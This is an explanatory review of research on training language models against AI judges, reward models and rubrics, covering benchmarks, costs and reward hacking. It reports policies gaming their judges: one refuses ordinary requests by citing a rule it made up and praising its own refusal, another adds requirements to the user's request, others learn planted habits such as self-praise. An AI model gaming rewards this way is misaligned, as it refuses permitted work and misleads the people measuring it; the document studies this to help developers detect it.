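A developer choosing a judge or reward model will usually look at a benchmark first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In most categories, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. One category instead uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests that the model doesn't strongly prefer one to another. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored highest overall, at 84.1%. Used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%.

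RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Only one of the seven benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, consists of open-ended chat, so the correlation is stronger evidence about maths, programming and facts than about conversation.

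The scores were much less useful for predicting reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them.

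It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy had developed from the same model. Reward models built on a different version of Llama often failed to improve the policy, even when they had some of the highest benchmark scores. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a top-scoring reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model. They tested only trained reward models, so it is unclear whether a prompted judge, which often comes from a different family than the policy, has the same problem.

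## What happens when a model is trained against a judge?

Researchers first used language models in reward training as substitutes for annotators. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, then trained an ordinary reward model on its choices. Many of the same researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained an assistant on crowdworkers' comparisons, but the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. As a result, the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

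The new method replaced human labels for harm with about ten written principles, which the team called a constitution. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, often several times. The team trained a model to imitate the final versions. This model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

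Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the evaluators had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older training data had rewarded evasion. Developers like written principles because they can edit a sentence to change what the reward favours, instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Bai and colleagues warned that automating these decisions could make them harder to inspect, which is one reason they had the model write out its reasoning.

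Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels for the same task, which *Constitutional AI* did not do. The table shows how often people preferred each trained policy to the starting model, and how often they rated its replies harmless in potentially harmful conversations.

| Source of the labels | Summaries: preferred to starting model | Helpful dialogue: preferred to starting model | Replies rated harmless |
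|---|---|---|---|
| people | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| language model | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. When people directly compared a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred the first 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is not a detectable difference. Combining both kinds of label didn't improve on human labels alone.

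*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes training on AI labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. Such training is therefore safe only to the extent that the two probabilities match on the answers it produces.

### Scoring answers during training

A reward model trained on a judge's labels can become outdated as the policy changes, just as one trained on human labels can. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried using the judge directly. The judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1 to get the reward. When both methods used the same small model as the judge, people preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time.

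For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting policy. People still preferred the trained policy's replies to the starting policy's 66% of the time, so a model can provide a useful reward for its own training.

Direct scoring saves the developer from labelling data and training a reward model, but the judge can still be unreliable on unusual answers. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, one policy's accuracy collapsed even though the judge had the correct answers.

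### Models that judge their own answers

Some developers now have the policy act as its own judge. Moonshot AI describes this approach in *Kimi K2* (2025). For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers, then ranks them by comparing them in pairs against lists of criteria. Some criteria express the company's values for its assistant, others are meant to prevent known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators wrote more for particular kinds of request.

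The critic first learns from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it using the policy's latest answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. For example, if the critic ranks a wrong solution to a maths problem above a right one, a rule can reveal the mistake, and the update can make the critic less likely to repeat it. Moonshot wants the critic to keep up with the policy and to apply what it learns from checkable tasks to tasks that can't be checked this way.

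This probably helps when judging an answer depends on facts or reasoning. But no rule can correct the critic when it overrates a flattering reply to the woman who fell out with her sister. *Kimi K2* reports that the method improved creative writing and the model's understanding of what users want, but it gives no figures for this, so it is unclear how much the updates contribute. When Moonshot checks whether an answer has followed complex instructions, it also runs a separate check for false claims of having done so.

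DeepSeek has changed its approach to conversation since R1, when it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer uses reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it collects prompts with rubrics (lists of criteria) and uses a *generative reward model*, which writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scoring "highly robust" and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it gives no measurements with these claims.

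The final V4 model learns from these rewards only indirectly. DeepSeek first uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as maths, coding and instruction following. It then trains the final model to match the specialists' output probabilities on text that the final model generates. If a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the final model could learn to do the same.

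Self-judging is convenient because the judge improves along with the policy, but models can be poor at recognising their own mistakes, as *JudgeBench* found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When one network both answers and judges, a rising score could mean that the answers have improved or that the judge has become more lenient. GRPO cancels leniency that raises every score in a group equally, but not a growing preference for a feature that only some of the answers have.

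### Training against a copy of a stronger judge

A developer needs a separate measure of quality to check whether a judge stays reliable during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, used a stronger language model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as a *reference judge*. The reference judge graded about 164,000 answers to varied requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these grades, then trained policies against these smaller judges.

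The smaller judges were of two kinds. *Non-reasoning* judges gave a grade immediately, while *reasoning* judges first wrote out their thinking. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. GRPO then trained them further, with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where ŝ is the smaller judge's grade and s is the reference judge's. A grade that is off by one point earns 0.99, and one that is off by four points earns 0.80. An invalid grade earns −1. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish their assessments properly. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

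Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reward for each answer was the judge's probability-weighted average grade. At intervals, the reference judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. Most eventually received the highest grade, 9, from the judge used in training, while the reference judge's grades rose at first and then fell. With larger training judges, the reference judge's grades peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

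A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the largest judge and a Llama policy, and the results were similar each time. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for reward models. Gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, but those used different judges and much smaller policies.

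The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed much more successful. The reference judge's grades for them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Training against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, so reasoning alone wasn't enough.

The next table compares four of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge and 0 means no more than chance.

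| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's final grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned only through GRPO | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | high |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on existing answers didn't predict how good the policies trained against it would be. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement of the four, but the reference judge rated its policies highly. The 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without imitation had almost the same agreement, but its policies ended up reward hacking. The smaller judge seems to have produced better policies because it was trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning.

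### The reference judge was wrong

Liu and colleagues read the highly rated answers and found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had fooled the reference judge. The policy refused ordinary requests, claimed that they broke a rule it had made up, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. For example, when a user asked for an essay about habits to change to become successful, the policy refused to write it, and the reference judge gave the refusal a 9.

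The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The judge already had instructions to look for answers written to get a high score. Liu and colleagues reworded the instructions several times and added rules aimed at this trick, but the reference judge still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Of the other models, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, the policy scored only 39.1%, and the policies that started from Qwen models didn't do as well.

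Another Llama policy learned from a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. It scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, close to o3 on both. This policy added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, so it favoured the policy's answer over one that followed the original request.

A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. A policy that exploits a flaw in a reasoning judge then has a good chance of fooling the reference judge too. Non-reasoning judges probably had more flaws of their own, which the reference judge could recognise. If so, training against either kind of judge led to reward hacking, but the reference judge could detect it only with the non-reasoning ones.

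A reference judge's grades are therefore not ground truth. If they fall while the training reward rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved or learned to fool both judges. A reference judge from another company is less likely to share the training judge's flaws, but GPT-4.1 was fooled as well.

Reading the answers exposed the problem, and it is quick enough to do regularly. At one minute each, 100 answers take less than two hours. A person would easily notice that a model has stopped writing essays, but could miss a gradual increase in flattery or unjustified confidence.

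### The cost of a judge that reasons

Reasoning makes each judgement more expensive. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on examples of the reference judge's reasoning at three levels of effort. The last column of the table applies their averages to the small training run of 76,800 answers from the earlier cost estimates.

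| Reasoning effort | Thinking tokens per judgement | Agreement with reference judge | Thinking tokens for 76,800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 79.9 | 3.3 million |
| medium | 200 | 86.0 | 15 million |
| high | 982 | 89.3 | 75 million |

Raising the judge's effort from low to medium adds 157 tokens per judgement and 6.1 points of agreement, while raising it from medium to high adds 781 tokens and only 3.3 points. The low-effort judge was trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 165,000, so the difference in reasoning may not explain all of its lower agreement.

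The differences in agreement understate the effect on training. Policies trained against the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained against the medium-effort judge. On average, the reference judge graded both groups lower than the policies trained against high-effort judges. But in at least one case it gave high grades for deception, so we can't conclude from the grades that the extra reasoning produced better answers.

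Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the judge would cost about $7,700 per run, not counting the cost of training it.

Comparing answers in pairs takes even more computation. In Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiments, an answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Doubling a group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. On the same machines, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that graded each answer separately, so the team didn't run larger pairwise experiments. Kimi K2's critic also works in pairs, so Moonshot presumably considers the extra computation worthwhile or has found ways to reduce it.

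### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A developer can look for flaws in a judge before training by giving it bad answers and counting how many it accepts. But a judge may accept several kinds of bad answer, and the policy may never produce some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both considerations in a measure called *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

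N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the policy's answers that contain the flaw, and f is the rate at which the judge mistakenly accepts such answers. Exposure is the expected number of mistaken rewards per step at the start of training.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them contain a certain flaw, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The judge then mistakenly rewards about 3.1 answers per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). If another flaw appears in only 0.5% of answers but the judge accepts 90% of those, it leads to about 1.2 mistaken rewards per step. The policy will initially receive more than twice as many rewards for the more common flaw, even though the judge is better at detecting it.

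Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. They also used a rule to check whether the answers were right, but its results didn't affect training. The study covered 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols, introductions without a solution and unsupported claims of being correct.

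The seven judges had between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, and their flaws didn't consistently decrease with size. The largest, released in 2026, accepted one meaningless symbol as a correct answer to 85% of the problems, though it rejected nearly all the other empty answers. The smallest, a model specialised in checking answers, accepted almost no empty answers.

On its own, the policy wrote only 19 answers out of about 175,000 that fell into any of the 14 categories, so Lyu and colleagues added such answers to the examples for a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs to separate the effect of how often the policy produced a flaw from the effect of how often the judge accepted it.

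Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation, which the researchers defined as a lasting rise of at least five percentage points in wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepted. In all 12, the first flaw to spread was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's error rate multiplied by the policy's production rate. That flaw ranked first on error rate in six runs, on production rate in two, and on neither in five.

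No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs, so the first flaw in the example would be above this level and the second below it. But a flaw that starts below 1.92 can still spread. In six separate runs with only two inserted flaws, the flaw with the higher exposure again spread first every time, but in three of them the other flaw later took over, even though its exposure started at only 0.89 to 1.46.

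These takeovers happen because GRPO calculates each answer's advantage relative to its group's average reward. Suppose most answers in each group have the first flaw and the judge accepts 60% of them, making the average reward about 0.6. If the policy still produces answers with another flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time, their average reward is higher, so GRPO reinforces them. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw spreads first, but a flaw that the judge accepts more often may replace it.

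### Accurate judges, hard prompts and patches

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned with the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on existing answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a stray symbol on 63% of the problems, and the original on 13%. Ordinary test answers seldom include such symbols, so accuracy hardly reflects this weakness.

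All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread. In the early steps, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, an accepted empty answer had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may have contributed to the result.

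A flaw typically collected between 234 and 804 mistaken rewards before it spread. At a constant three per step, it would take about 170 steps to collect 500, but in practice it takes less time because each reward makes the flaw more common. Exposure can therefore also roughly predict when exploitation will begin.

Blocking one flaw in a judge may only briefly delay the spread of another. In four additional runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of empty answer. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would spread first in three of these runs, while the judge's error rate did so in none. In the two runs where they blocked the flaw that had originally spread first, another flaw spread instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. A developer who patches a judge therefore also needs to calculate the exposure of the remaining flaws.

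### From maths to conversation

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, maths problems with known answers, and flaws that the researchers deliberately inserted. In the main runs, empty answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would normally have. The two-flaw runs were more realistic, at only 3% to 3.8%, but covered just two judges.

Exposure also helps only with flaws that a developer already knows to look for. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reference judge's grades began to rise quickly only after at least 700 steps, more than twice the length of Lyu and colleagues' runs. If the policy rarely or never invented rules before training, the exposure for this trick would have been near zero. Measuring exposure again during training might catch such a trick as it becomes more common, but only if somebody has noticed it.

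In conversation, some of the most worrying flaws are already common, so nobody needs to insert them. Suppose 20% of a policy's replies to people in a quarrel wrongly take the user's side, and the judge overrates 30% of those. If each training step included 256 replies to people in a quarrel, about 15 would get too much reward. The 1.92 level doesn't apply here, because a chat judge usually grades an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. The calculation could still help a developer decide which flaws to examine first, though people would have to identify the judge's mistakes.

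## Do rubrics make the judge dependable?

A single grade makes a judge's mistakes hard to find because it doesn't show what the judge gave credit for. Many developers therefore give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and have it mark each criterion as met or not met. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, can't trace the idea to any single paper. Developers' prompts for judges became more detailed over time.

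### From a checklist to a reward

Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive if the criterion describes something the answer should do and negative if it describes a fault. The judge returns g_k = 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

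$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The answer earns the weight of every desired feature it has and every fault it avoids, as a share of the total weight.

For the woman who has fallen out with her sister, a developer might want a reply that suggests a practical way to get in touch (weight 3), asks what the argument was about (weight 2) and acknowledges that the silence hurts (weight 1). Blaming the sister without knowing her side is a fault with weight −2, and a reply that avoids it earns 2 points. A reply that suggests a letter, acknowledges the hurt and blames nobody, but doesn't ask about the argument, earns 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 of 8 possible points, or 0.75.

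If the judge mistakes "whatever you argued about, it can be mended" for a question about the argument, the reward rises to 1.0. If the other seven replies in a GRPO group all score 0.75, the mistake gives this reply an advantage of about 2.6. But a developer who reads the verdicts can at least see which criterion the judge got wrong.

### Who writes the criteria?

The best-known rubrics are those in *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). At two minutes per criterion, writing them would have taken about 1,600 hours. That is expensive, but developers can reuse rubrics, as they can a trained reward model.

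HealthBench subtracts points for faults and divides the result by the total positive points available. The reply to the woman would score 4/6, or 0.67, and blaming the sister would lower it to 0.33. The two formulas are equivalent for GRPO because, on any one prompt, they differ only by a fixed shift and scale, which the advantage calculation removes.

Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion still takes judgement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, reports that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 when compared with 60,896 grades from physicians. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge recognises met criteria and how well it recognises unmet ones, so 1 is perfect and a judge that marks everything as met gets at most 0.5. Physicians don't always agree with one another either. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of them on 82,500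 decisions about Chinese medical answers and found substantial but uneven agreement.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, instead had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The models worked from a reference answer, so the criteria often contain the solution. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, one criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The judge only has to check for that dose, which is much easier than working it out.

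The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a weighted sum gave the reward. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10. The single grade worked better overall, so the most successful version didn't use a weighted sum at all. Compared with grading without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

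A smaller experiment used HealthBench's own prompts, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' rubrics. In every row of the table, the judge gave a single grade during training.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| only the prompt | 23.9 |
| a reference answer | 31.7 |
| a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| a rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
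| a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |

The reference answer alone accounted for about two thirds of the largest gain. Turning that answer into criteria added another four points, and the model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians'. Rubrics helped small judge models most, perhaps because a specific criterion is easier to check than overall quality.

The HealthBench gains may come partly from how they were measured. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the main results, again with rubrics. A policy that had learned to satisfy this judge would score well even if its answers hadn't improved. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice test, which doesn't have this problem.

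### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Developers often use weak judges because they are cheap. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. If the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer, judging the 76,800 answers in the small run costs about $46 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,040 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

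Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, examined how a weak judge affects training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the Qwen model's answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. Any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the criteria.

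On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%. Training made the difference much larger. At each check, the team took the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

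By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The true share may be higher, because the measure leaves out credit that only one or two panel members rejected. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise, so a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, were similar. The score under the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

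Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts.
- In 35%, it treated something the answer only implied, or left out, as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29%, it accepted something related to the criterion but different from it.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A developer could reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges giving high marks for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is entirely missing, another weakness that could matter in conversation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a reference judge, rubrics did not prevent reward hacking with a non-reasoning judge.

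The panel's judgments are imperfect. Against experts' labels on a separate set of answers, its members had macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81, compared with about 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. But gpt-oss-120b did as well as the panel on this test, which supports using it as the strong judge.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

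$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ln p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ln p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right]$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

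The method works because a model can satisfy a rubric far better when it can read the criteria than when it has to guess them. Judged by the panel, the original model's medical answers earned a reward of 0.25 without the criteria and 0.75 with them. No trained policy came close to 0.75 without seeing the criteria.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward didn't reveal this peak, because it kept rising until about the end. With gpt-oss-120b, the gap was still closing at the last check, so the policy kept getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria, which is an improvement only if those criteria are the right ones.

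### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the gpt-oss-120b run with the original model on 500 prompts. The models on the judging panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings on these prompts and on HealthBench.

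| Quality | Medical prompts: original | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in most other ways. Their average length on the medical prompts grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and they contained more false claims.

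The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The proportion of safety disclaimers it supplied rose from 26% to 60%.

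The yes-or-no format probably makes this worse. Once an answer fails a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", further false claims don't lower the score on that criterion, and each extra sentence could still meet another criterion.

The missing criteria are hard to write in advance because an answer can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the fault criteria from their model-written rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that models have trouble predicting which faults a policy will develop.

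The 78.4% figure may overstate the damage. The judges without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training produced. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. There, the judges without a rubric preferred the original on 57% of the prompts where both ways of judging produced a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline.

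A stronger judge helped somewhat. In medicine, the drop in overall quality was less than half as large with gpt-oss-120b as with GPT-4o-mini. But even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would still favour long, complete answers if the rubric does. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from this reversal and tries to correct it by changing the weighted sum.

### Planting biases in a judge

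In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem easier to study by planting one known bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds an irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular format.

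The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the four biases, once on instruction-following prompts and once on HealthBench. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It never adopted blessings in the instruction-following run or the special format in the HealthBench run, perhaps because it rarely produced them there.

The odds ratio in the next table measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so 1 means no association.

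| Training prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructions | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| instructions | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both sets of prompts, exploitation began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. This makes sense because GRPO reinforces everything a good answer contains. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a bias toward agreeing with the user should be among the first that a chat policy exploits, since good answers agree with users who are right.

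Habits then spread faster when the policy could produce them easily. When asked directly, the model produced the special format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the other features, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up.

Exploitation made the model worse. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard scores often barely changed, so a general chat benchmark might not reveal the problem.

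Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without seeing the planted bonus. Its best version placed the start of exploitation an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a stylistic habit is easier to notice when comparing early and late answers.

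### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Rubric Dropout (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. All answers in a GRPO group share the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

In the example of the two sisters, suppose the method drops the question about the argument. The reply with the mistaken credit and the replies without it then all score 6 out of 6, so the mistake gives that reply no advantage in that step. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, and the method adds no cost.

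Near-duplicate criteria can undermine the random dropping of criteria. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, so all three are removed half the time. Yang and colleagues report that it improved results further.

They trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to two other sets of prompts, the hard part of HealthBench and the science benchmark ResearchQA. The table gives Sonnet's scores, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

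| Policy and test | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

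Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ResearchQA, stopping ordinary training at its peak, near step 200, would have produced a policy ten points better than the average late in training with dropout. But a developer needs a stronger judge or some other warning sign to find that peak. Dropout is useful to a developer who has neither, although it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

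### Attacking the rubric before training

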